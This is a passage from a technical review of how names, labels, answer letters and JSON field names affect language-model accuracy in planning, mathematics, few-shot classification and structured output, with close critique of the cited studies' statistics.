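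The drops for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large to be due to chance, even if no task was solved in both versions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a net loss of 14 tasks would be significant under the McNemar test only if no more than about 44 of the 360 tasks changed result, and the number that did can't be worked out from the totals. Some of the changes are clearly noise or close to it. After the renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in a domain about collecting spanners. Names may therefore have no effect on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro finds a plan, though a small effect seems more likely.

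Models have lost much less to renaming since 2023, but the improvement is uneven. GPT-4 lost practically all of its successes, o1-preview lost 46% under the Mystery names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% on far harder tasks. But GPT-5 lost a larger share than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it solved more tasks with the original names, so a better planner isn't necessarily less dependent on names. Training to reason at length probably explains much of the improvement, but these comparisons can't prove it because the models also differ in size, training data and much else. The comparisons also include none of the strongest models of late 2026.

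#### Recognising a problem in disguise

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that the model often worked out which domain it had been given. A grid where an agent can push objects but not pull them is recognisable as the puzzle game Sokoban, whatever the names are. The model consistently identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. As with code, renaming doesn't fully prevent recall.

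If such memories explained Gemini 3.1 Pro's good results, it should have lost more in the domains that it didn't recognise. The totals for each group are:

| Domains | Original names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport) | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner) | 141 | 134 |

The model lost seven tasks in each group, so recall of the domains doesn't seem to have kept its score up. The domains differ in other ways, though, and a model could recognise a domain without writing that down. Corrêa and colleagues generated all the tasks from scratch, so the model can't have memorised the plans.

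#### The extra work

Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. This suggests that the model needs less reasoning when the names are good, and that it can compensate for their absence by reasoning for longer. If so, the change in accuracy alone understates the effect of the names, and accuracy may drop further if a user caps the reasoning length.

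Some of the increase, however, may only reflect how many tokens the names take to write. A random string usually takes several tokens where a word like `stack` takes one or two, so the same chain of thought would be longer. o1-preview's times are better evidence, because the Mystery names are ordinary English words and still doubled the time per problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested coding agents on renamed repositories, and the agents also took many more steps but fixed only somewhat fewer bugs.

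### Hard to solve or hard to read

A planning problem can be difficult because it needs a long and intricate plan, or because its description is hard to follow. Comparing different problems usually mixes the two. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated them by renaming 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. At each stage they replaced a larger share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. Every problem kept the same rules, the same goal and the same shortest plan. These are the results for Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024:

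| Share of names replaced | Valid plans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% | 52.0–79.9% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 47.0–75.8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 32.9–62.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 24.2–53.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 26.3–55.4% |

The model failed on 13 of the 40 problems with the original names and on 24 with all names replaced. The plan lengths and goals stayed the same, so they can't explain the 11 additional failures. The model never declined to answer, and the new failures came from malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold.

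Forty problems are enough to detect the overall drop but not to determine the shape of the curve. The difference between the first and last rows would be significant in a McNemar test unless the full renaming also led the model to solve at least eight of the 13 problems it had failed before. The last two rows, for example, differ by only one problem, which is too little to show a trend between them.

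Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the vocabulary. But renaming also makes a problem look less like the many Blocksworld examples in the training text, so some of the drop could come from the model no longer recalling those examples. The main result is also hard to reconcile with another test in the same study, where the same model solved 30% of 40 problems with ordinary names and 35% of a separate 40 with uninformative ones. The two sets contained different problems, so comparing them is weak evidence about renaming. However, the model's scores on ordinary Blocksworld were 30% on one set and 67.5% on another, which shows how much the results depend on which problems the researchers choose. They did not test any closed frontier model.

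### Variable names in mathematics

Mathematics problems also state their own rules, and their variable names usually carry very little information. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. They made four renamed versions of each problem. In one problem, which asks for the proportions that give a buoy the greatest volume $V$ for a fixed surface area, $V$ became `volume` (descriptive), `calendar` (unrelated), `surfacearea` (misleading) or `mnbvcxza` (garbled). A fifth version changed the problem itself but kept the method of solution, here by replacing the buoy's two cones with one.

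They tested 18 models, with one answer per problem. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in per cent, and the average change across all 18 in percentage points.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Changed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
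| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
| Average change (18 models) | – | −0.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.2 | −10.0 |

All the new names are longer than the single letters they replace, so the descriptive version is a better baseline than the original. Compared with that version, unhelpful names lowered the models' scores by about two points on average. The drop was almost the same whether the names were unrelated, misleading or garbled. Calling a volume `surfacearea` in a problem about surface area did barely more harm than calling it `calendar`. This matches the experiments in which models executed renamed code step by step. The totals don't rule out that misleading names led models to particular wrong answers on a few problems, since the researchers didn't count how often this happened.

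Hao and colleagues also report the share of originally solved problems that a model failed after renaming, which makes the effect look far larger than the change in accuracy does. Pooled over all models, this share is 30.0% for descriptive names, 33.6% for unrelated ones and 35.7% for both misleading and garbled ones. But descriptive names lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the models must have started solving nearly as many problems as they stopped solving. Most of the 30% is therefore probably variation between runs. Unhelpful names can account for something closer to the four to six points by which their shares exceed that 30%.

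The same doubt applies to their account of how renaming causes failures. When a model failed a renamed problem, its solution usually had less in common with its earlier correct solution than when it succeeded. They call this self-inconsistency under changed names. But a failed second attempt at the original problem might well differ just as much from the earlier solution, so the comparison needs such attempts as a control.

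#### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

Strong models lost more points in absolute terms than weak ones when names were garbled, mainly because they started with higher scores. GPT-4o lost 28% of its score and Claude Opus 4 lost 19%, compared with 7 to 9% for o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This resembles the pattern in planning.

A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, doesn't fit this pattern. On a sample of 100 problems, its accuracy fell by 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones and 11.8 with garbled ones. Each comparison used the 85 to 87 problems that had usable answers. Only the drop with garbled names was significant by itself (p = 0.021), and it would not be significant after a Holm correction for the five versions tested. The sample is too small to show that this model is more sensitive to names than its predecessors, but the results don't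 support the idea that the effect has disappeared.

Small models can be much more sensitive to renaming, even on easier material. Hao and colleagues tried the renaming with six models on 159 of the harder problems from the MATH benchmark, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 21.4 points lower with garbled names. They also cite RRB, a 2026 benchmark that makes 13 kinds of automatic text changes to AIME contest problems. Frontier models were largely resilient to those changes.

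### Changed names and changed problems

In the Putnam experiment, changing the problem lowered accuracy by 10 points on average, about three times as much as garbling the names. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of strong models is transferring a method to a new setting, but the comparison is uneven because a rewritten problem may be harder. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash compare each pair without access to any results, and it rated 487 of the rewritten problems harder than the originals and 27 easier. Among the 537 pairs it rated equally hard, changing the problem lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on average and the worst kind of renaming lowered it by 2.0, a much smaller gap than across all pairs.

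*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made an earlier comparison of this kind by turning school arithmetic word problems into templates and changing the names of people and things, the numbers, or both. Accuracy was more sensitive to the numbers than to the names, but new numbers, unlike new names, can make the arithmetic harder. The models tested date from 2024 or before, and the names were ordinary ones, such as those of children in a story, so changing them was milder than replacing $r$ with `qzxwvtnp`.

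Models can be sensitive to wording even in formal notation. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues studied models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026). When they restated a theorem in an equivalent form, such as by reordering its arguments or rearranging the algebra, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes went from solving it nearly every time to almost never solving it. Most of these rewrites go beyond renaming, so the results don't show how much names matter in Lean.

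Their remedy should work for names too. It divides a fixed number of attempts among several equivalent versions of the problem and keeps any proof that Lean accepts. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of attempts on one version and 20% on another. Sixteen attempts on the first version have a 15% chance of producing at least one proof ($1 - 0.99^{16}$), while eight attempts on each have an 85% chance ($1 - 0.99^{8} \times 0.8^{8}$). Nobody needs to know beforehand which version is easier. Olejniczak and colleagues found that this method improved robustness and proved more theorems with the same number of attempts. It also suits planning problems, because a program can generate the renamed versions, translate the plans back and check each one with a validator.

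## Class labels in worked examples and answer options

In the planning and mathematics problems, the prompt said what each name meant. A classification prompt often leaves that to the labels' ordinary sense and the demonstrations. The table shows four film reviews that could serve as demonstrations, with four ways of labelling them:

| Review | Correct | Random | Swapped | Meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
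| "A moving film" | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Dull and far too long" | negative | negative | positive | bar |
| "I laughed the whole way through" | positive | positive | negative | foo |
| "A waste of two hours" | negative | positive | positive | bar |

The prompt then ends with a new review, "Beautifully acted", and the model has to supply the label.

With correct labels, the ordinary meaning of the words and the demonstrations both point to "positive", which gives the baseline. Random labels follow no rule, so they test whether a model needs one. Demonstrations with random labels still show that the inputs are film reviews and that the answer is one of two words, and about half of the labels are correct by chance. With swapped labels, the ordinary meaning points to "positive" but the demonstrations point to "negative". "Foo" and "bar" have no useful ordinary meaning, so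 a model can reliably answer "foo" only if it has learned the pairing from the demonstrations. It can learn the pairing only if the experimenter uses the two words consistently, and some experiments with nonsense labels don't.

### From misleading instructions to swapped labels

Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick reported in 2021 that models trained on a handful of examples learned about as fast with misleading instructions as with good ones. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The answer words mattered more than the instructions. Models learned more slowly when they had to answer with unrelated words, or with "yes" and "no" reversed.

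In 2022, Min and colleagues found that random labels in demonstrations lowered accuracy only slightly in 12 models, including GPT-3. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 and PaLM families with swapped labels. The large models followed the swapped labels, while the small ones mostly kept to the ordinary meaning of the words. Large models were also better at learning meaningless labels. The two papers' findings are compatible because random labels give a model no rule to follow, even if it can follow one when the labels are swapped.

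Newer results cast some doubt on the claim that random labels do little harm, at least in small models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations given to seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On tasks that require reading a text, such as sentiment analysis, accuracy clearly depended on that share. When a quarter of the labels or fewer were correct, adding demonstrations made the results worse.

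### Can small models follow swapped labels?

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, concluded that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in small models. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. If $t$ is the true label of an item, $\phi(t)$ the swapped label and $y$ the model's answer, the rate is

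$$P\big(y = t \ \text{ and } \ y = \phi(t)\big).$$

But the swap gives every item a label other than its true one, so no answer can match both the swapped label and the true label. A model that followed the swapped labels perfectly would score zero, and so would a model that ignored them. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, where each label is replaced by the next one in a cycle. The zero follows from the definition of the score and is not evidence about how the models behave.

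The results for the film reviews in SST-2 make this concrete. With eight swapped demonstrations, 47.4% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true label and 52.6% matched the swapped one. The two figures add up to 100% because every answer that counts has to match one label or the other. So the share of answers that followed the swap is simply 100% minus the accuracy, and Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures give it for all eight models:

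| Model | Errors with 8 correct demonstrations | Followed the swap: 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.1% | 21.5% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.5% | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 7.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.3% | 23.9% | 32.0% | 44.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 12.7% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
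| Gemma-3-12B | 6.9% | 9.9% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.3% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

All eight models moved towards the swapped labels, and moved further with more demonstrations, but none applied the swap nearly as reliably as the ordinary labels. The data therefore support the claim that eight demonstrations are too few for models of this size to adopt a swap fully, but they don't show that the models can't do it. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that followed the swap nearly doubled between four and eight demonstrations, with no sign of levelling off.

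A share near 50% is ambiguous, since a confused model guessing between two labels would also produce it. Only the base model's 62.6% is clearly above what guessing would give. AG News, a set of news articles with four possible topics, makes it easier to distinguish confusion from following the swapped labels. Swapping the labels cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of its answers matched the swapped label used in the demonstrations, compared with the 18.7% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong labels. On this task, the swapped labels mostly made the model less accurate and did little to steer it towards the labels demonstrated.

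Each prompt also began by telling the model to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, so a model that used the labels' ordinary meaning and called a good film POS was following the instruction. The demonstrations conflicted with that instruction, and a person might well have assumed that they contained a mistake.

With more demonstrations, a model can learn to follow swapped labels. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model came to follow swapped labels for financial news, though it needed many more demonstrations than it did to take on a persona. Wang and colleagues also report that all seven of their small models learned swapped labels, with scores that rose as they added demonstrations. However, they measured the gain over a prompt without demonstrations, and a model can show such a gain without learning anything.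 For example, a model that gives the ordinary answer 80% of the time gets only 20% on a two-way test scored by the swapped labels. If the demonstrations confused it into guessing, it would get about 50%, a gain of 30 points.

None of these newer tests included a current large model. The 2023 results of Wei and colleagues suggest that such a model would follow a consistent swap more readily than a small one, but instruction tuning may reduce this tendency. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models rely more on the ordinary meaning of labels, and in the table above the instruction-tuned Llama followed the swap less often than its base version.

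### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when the demonstrations all have the same label. The main task was to name an animal from a short description, using prompts with lines such as "barks, fetches sticks: dog". All eight demonstrations had the label "cat", and the test item described a dog. An answer counted as correct if the model gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

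| Base model | Correct, all labels "cat" | Correct, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% |

The collapse also occurred in three other two-way tasks (sentiment, temperature and size), which Liu ran on three of the six models. With four possible animals, the same three models fell to zero, from between 78% and 92%.

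The size of the drop is less informative than it looks. Four of the six models were right only 51 to 60% of the time with balanced labels, little better than guessing, although Liu reports 90 to 100% without any demonstrations for Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B. In those four models, identical labels replaced near-random answers with a consistent "cat", rather than disrupting a task the models had been doing well from the demonstrations. Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of a model that could do the task but failed when the labels were identical.

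#### Is "cat" a reasonable answer?

The prompts contain no instruction, so the model has to infer the task, and eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always the same. Liu grants this for a learner that weighs possible tasks by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the eight demonstrations all describe cats. If the task is to name the animal and half of the animals are dogs, eight cats in a row have a probability of $(1/2)^8 = 1/256$. If the task is always to answer "cat", they are certain. Even somebody who starts out thinking that the first task is 100 times as likely as the second should end up with odds of

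$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1/256} = 2.56$$

in favour of the constant answer, a probability of 72%. Any dogs among the eight would make the case stronger still.

This explains the result with eight identical labels, but not what happens when one label differs. A single "dog" shows that the answer isn't always "cat", yet Qwen3-8B got only 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat". One corrective demonstration just before the test item raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same demonstration at the start of the prompt had no effect. The order of the demonstrations shouldn't matter if the task stays the same throughout, so the models seem to give the most recent label much more weight than it deserves.

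Liu's own argument against the Bayesian account relies on nonsense labels. When every demonstration was labelled "foo", four models gave "foo" a probability above 92% as the next word. When the labels were a random mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the five words together received 42 to 67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu expects a Bayesian learner to treat such a mix as uninformative and go back to sensible answers like "dog". However, the mix is informative, because after eight odd little words in a row the ninth answer will probably be another, and a person continuing the list would be unlikely to write "dog".

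Liu's conclusion that models treat the demonstrated labels as a complete list of permitted answers is too strong, since a third or more of the probability went to words outside the nonsense set. An experiment with real animal names also counts against it. When the labels included "cat", "bird" and "fish" but never "dog", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still gave "dog" probabilities of 0.35 and 0.41 for a description of a dog, and answered correctly 44% and 46% of the time. Pythia-1B gave "dog" a probability of only 0.04. The two newer models apparently inferred from the labels that the task was to name animals, so they could use a name that was not on the list.

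#### The patching experiment

To find where the labels take effect in Pythia-1B, Liu ran the model on a prompt with balanced labels and saved the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Liu then copied the outputs from layers 7, 10 and 11 into a run where every label was "cat". The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 on the balanced prompt. Liu puts the recovery at 98.4% of the gap, with a 95% interval from 84% to 112%. These three layers ranked second among the 560 possible sets of three, and the average set recovered 18%.

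So these three layers carry nearly all of the demonstrated labels' influence on the answer. It is less clear that they are, as Liu describes them, a circuit for a particular kind of failure, because switching off their most influential attention heads did not bring "dog" back and also lowered accuracy with balanced labels. The heads probably pass on whatever labels the demonstrations contain, which is useful whenever the labels are good.

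Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B and found that the model favoured the correct animal almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11. With identical labels, this fell to zero by layer 14. Liu argues that no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer and then discard it. But the rate also fell with balanced labels, to 49%, so the late drop isn't specific to identical labels. A model can also recognise that a description is of a dog before applying any rule about the description, including the rule that the answer is always "cat".

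In practice, the risk comes from software that picks demonstrations by their similarity to the input, because it may return examples that all have the same label. Liu suggests ending the prompt with a correctly labelled example of another class. Stating the task in an instruction would probably help too, as it did with the underspecified prompts that Pecher and colleagues studied. Chat models may be less vulnerable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 18 points when the prompt used its normal chat format, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with identical labels than with balanced ones.

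### Letters in front of answer options

Unlike option names such as Cooperate and Defect, the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question don't describe the answers, but a model can still choose one letter more often than the others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave Llama-30B 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly over the letters. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on the MMLU benchmark rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when they moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

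A is normally also the first option, so this could be a preference for the letter or for the position. Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately with GPT-3.5-turbo. Their measure of bias was the standard deviation of four accuracy figures, one each for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. With the letters in their usual order, it was 5.5 points. They then shuffled the letters, so that the options might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom and each letter appeared in every position. The bias between letters was still 5.1 points, which a preference for position could not produce. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the answer, the bias between positions was only 1.0 point.

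Shuffling the letters is a cleaner test than removing them, because removing them also changes what the model has to write. In some of the other 19 models, a good deal of bias remained without letters, and in two Llama 2 models it grew slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Models can therefore also prefer certain positions, but this preference varies more between models than the preference for certain letters.

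Letter labels can counteract a model's preference for certain positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer in questions they write themselves. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Without letters, the correct answer shifted towards the first position across models. Replacing letters with numbers seems to matter less. *MORABLES* (2025) found practically no difference for GPT-4o, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with letters and Llama 3.3 did slightly better with numbers.

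### How much letter bias remains

Newer experiments mostly keep the letters in order and move the answers, so they measure the combined effect of letter and position. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options so that each answer appeared once under every letter. At least one rotation changed the chosen answer on 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B.

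An answer that changes with the order doesn't imply a favourite letter. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more questions than GPT-4.1 mini, but its accuracy hardly depended on which letter was correct (a standard deviation of 0.4 points, against 2.0). Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, showed exactly how the two are related. If a model sticks to the same answer through all four rotations, it chooses each letter once. Only questions on which the answer changes can make the overall shares of the letters uneven, so

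$$\text{unevenness of all answers} = \text{share of questions that change} \times \text{unevenness on those questions},$$

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Say a model changes its answer on 20% of questions, and on those it picks A 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. The unevenness on those questions is 8.7 points, and over all questions it is $0.2 \times 8.7 = 1.7$ points. A model that changed its answers four times as often with a quarter of the lean would have the same overall figure.

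Ok and colleagues tested two remedies on 41 open models. The first, devised by Zheng and colleagues, estimates a model's preference for each letter on a small sample and divides it out. It made the answers that changed with option order less skewed towards particular letters, but barely affected how many changed. The second combines the probabilities from each order and its reverse, and it cut the number of changes by about a third. Accuracy had varied by 16.7 points depending on which letter marked the correct answer. Each method roughly halved that range, and using both reduced it to about 5 points. But the second method also raised the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

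Ok and colleagues also tested three recent OpenAI models on MMLU questions. As a control, which many such experiments lack, they asked the same question a second time in the same order.

| Model | Answer changed when asked again | Answer changed when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The order made a detectable difference only for GPT-6 Luna. A conservative test detected no bias towards a particular letter in any of the three models. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 34% of questions across the four orders, but the order can't explain all of those changes. Some of the changes that Hanna and Feng counted may also be ordinary variation between runs.

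Letting a model reason before it answers usually reduces position bias, but not always. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For DeepSeek-V4, the gap was 8.1 points when it answered directly and 1.5 when it reasoned step by step. For GPT-5.2, it was 3.6 points either way, and 20.8 points on Chinese versions of the questions even with step-by-step reasoning.

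#### Letters in the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also create a preference for a letter. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, Li and colleagues measured a gap of 15.3 points without demonstrations and 56.9 points with five. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the gap grew from 1.6 to 10.1 points. Li and colleagues suspect that some letters were the correct answer more often than others in the demonstrations, which would be a milder form of the imbalance in Liu's experiment with eight cats.

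Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, demonstrated this kind of copying with questions made of random words, where no answer is better than another. They put the "correct" option under the same letter in all five demonstrations and in the test questions. Guessing would score 25%, but some of the 13 open models they tested (8 to 32 billion parameters) scored above 95%. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the demonstrated answers in its reasoning. Copying the letter is reasonable when a question is meaningless, but it can inflate a model's score on a real benchmark.

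Their remedy is to put a dash in front of every option and have the model write out its answer in full. A second program then matches that answer to the closest option. On five real benchmarks, this cut the variance in accuracy between positions to about a third on average. The improvement ranged from a factor of nine on CommonsenseQA to almost nothing on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Much of the improvement may come from making the demonstrations harder to copy, because on most of the benchmarks the researchers had also moved the correct answers in the demonstrations. On GPQA, where they left the demonstrations alone, the variance fell by about half.

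Corrections like the one by Zheng and colleagues require probabilities, but many commercial services return only text. *GYROval* therefore calls reordering the options the only workable remedy for their models. The dashes are another remedy, and they need one call per question instead of the four needed for a full rotation of four options.

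## Field names and tool names

The letter in front of an answer option carries no information about the answer, but the name of a field in a form usually does. Developers often have a model write its output in JSON, a format made up of named fields, so that another program can read it. A *schema* lists the fields and the type of value each one can hold. Suppose a prompt contains "Ada Lovelace (1815–1852)" and the schema has a single field for a whole number. Depending on the name of that field, the right output is one of these:

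```json
{"born": 1815}
{"died": 1852}
```

The two schemas differ only in the field's name, the *schema key*. The key is the only indication of which year the developer wants, so it acts as an instruction and the model should follow it. It would be more surprising if a model did arithmetic better or worse because the field where it shows its working was called `steps` instead of `reasoning`.

Both effects are possible because a model writes the key before the value. When it writes the value, the key is already part of the text it is continuing, just like the prompt.

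### What constrained decoding leaves in place

Many systems enforce the schema with *constrained decoding*, which blocks every next token that would break the format. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at step $t$, and $\mathcal{V}_t$ the set of tokens that the schema permits there. The software sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

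$$q_t(v) = \begin{cases} p_t(v)/Z_t & \text{if } v \in \mathcal{V}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in \mathcal{V}_t} p_t(u)$$

Suppose that after `"born":` the model gives 1815 a probability of 0.60 and 1852 a probability of 0.05, treating each year as one token. The remaining 0.35 goes to tokens that can't begin a whole number, such as a quotation mark. After rescaling, 1815 has a probability of $0.60/0.65 \approx 0.92$ and 1852 has 0.08. Rescaling divides the probability of every permitted token by the same $Z_t$, so 1815 is still twelve times as likely as 1852, and the ratio between any other two permitted tokens is also unchanged. If the key has made one permitted value more likely than another, the constraint doesn't undo that.

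The constraint also applies to the key. The model can generate only the tokens of the prescribed name there, so it has to continue from that name even if it would otherwise have generated a different word.

Enforcing a format can change accuracy whatever the fields are called. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measures the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it separately on three models. Requesting it changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), however, constraints raised the accuracy of six small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models by 1 to 3 points when they answered in JSON. Those models had first reasoned in ordinary text, which may explain the difference. An experiment on names therefore has to apply the same constraint with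 every name.

### A key that is a whole instruction

Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, varied the name of an output field for seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The output had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field was called either `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". Le used the longer name in the schema shown in the prompt, in the key that the decoder forced the model to write, in both, or in neither. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, at temperature 0.

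| Model | Neither | Key only | Prompt only | Both | Effect of key alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 73.1 | +4.3 (2.1 to 6.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | 84.2 | 88.1 | +7.8 (5.8 to 9.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | 77.0 | 76.7 | +6.4 (3.4 to 9.6) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 91.1 | +2.2 (0.6 to 3.8) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 23.7 | +6.0 (3.6 to 8.3) |
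| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.5 | 63.5 | 68.5 | −12.1 (−15.1 to −9.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | −3.2 (−5.4 to −1.0) |

The key alone made a significant difference to every model, but it helped five of them and harmed two. Its effect also depended on the prompt. Le measures this with an interaction term,

$$\Delta_{\text{int}} = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{prompt}} - R_{\text{key}} + R_{\text{neither}},$$

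where $R$ is accuracy. The term is zero if the key has the same effect whether or not the prompt contains the sentence. For Llama-3.2-3B it was +17.1 points (13.2 to 21.0), because the key lowered accuracy by 12.1 points when the prompt said `steps` and raised it by 5.0 when the prompt contained the sentence too. For Qwen2.5-7B it was −3.9 (−6.4 to −1.4), so there the two placements partly duplicated each other.

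When the sentence is only in the key, the prompt shows the model one format and the decoder forces another. A developer who renames a field would normally change it in both places. The closest comparison to that is between the columns "Neither" and "Both", where six of the seven models improved by 3.3 to 14.3 points and Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.0. So the losses of the two Llama models may come from the mismatch rather than from the wording of the key.

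The effect kept the same direction for some models but not all. When Le repeated the experiment three times at temperature 0.8, the key alone still helped Qwen2.5-7B (+7.9) and harmed Llama-3.2-3B (−13.6), but its effect on the DeepSeek model changed from +6.4 to −13.4. On Math500, a set of harder problems, the key had a clear effect at temperature 0 on only two models, lowering accuracy by 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model and 4.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

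Le also derives a condition that guarantees a better key stays better under the constraint. Rescaling preserves the model's preferences at each step, but over a long answer it can still lead to text that the model would rarely have written. Let $T$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the constrained and unconstrained text of the field. Then the constraint can change expected accuracy by at most $\sqrt{T/2}$. If $T$ is 0.02 for both keys, each key's accuracy can change by up to 10 percentage points, so only an advantage of more than 20 points is guaranteed to remain. Le didn't measure $T$, so the bound can't explain why one model gained and another lost.

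The bigger limitation is that the key was a twelve-word instruction. The experiment shows that a model can follow an instruction written as a key, but it doesn't show whether ordinary names such as `steps` and `reasoning` have different effects. Le tested no closed models and no current large models.

### The field that raised accuracy from 4.5% to 95%

*Bad Schemas could break your LLM Structured Outputs* (2024), a blog post from the makers of the structured-output library Instructor, reports that renaming a single field from `final_choice` to `answer` raised accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions from 4.5% to 95%. This claim has been widely repeated.

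However, the field before it, a list of candidate answers, had also changed, from `potential_final_choices` to `potential_final_answers`. The post shows why this mattered with a question whose correct answer was 100. The model reached 100 in its written reasoning, listed the choices "60", "100", "80" and "120", and then entered 2 as its final choice. That was the position of 100 in the list, counting from one, but the scorer required the value 100.

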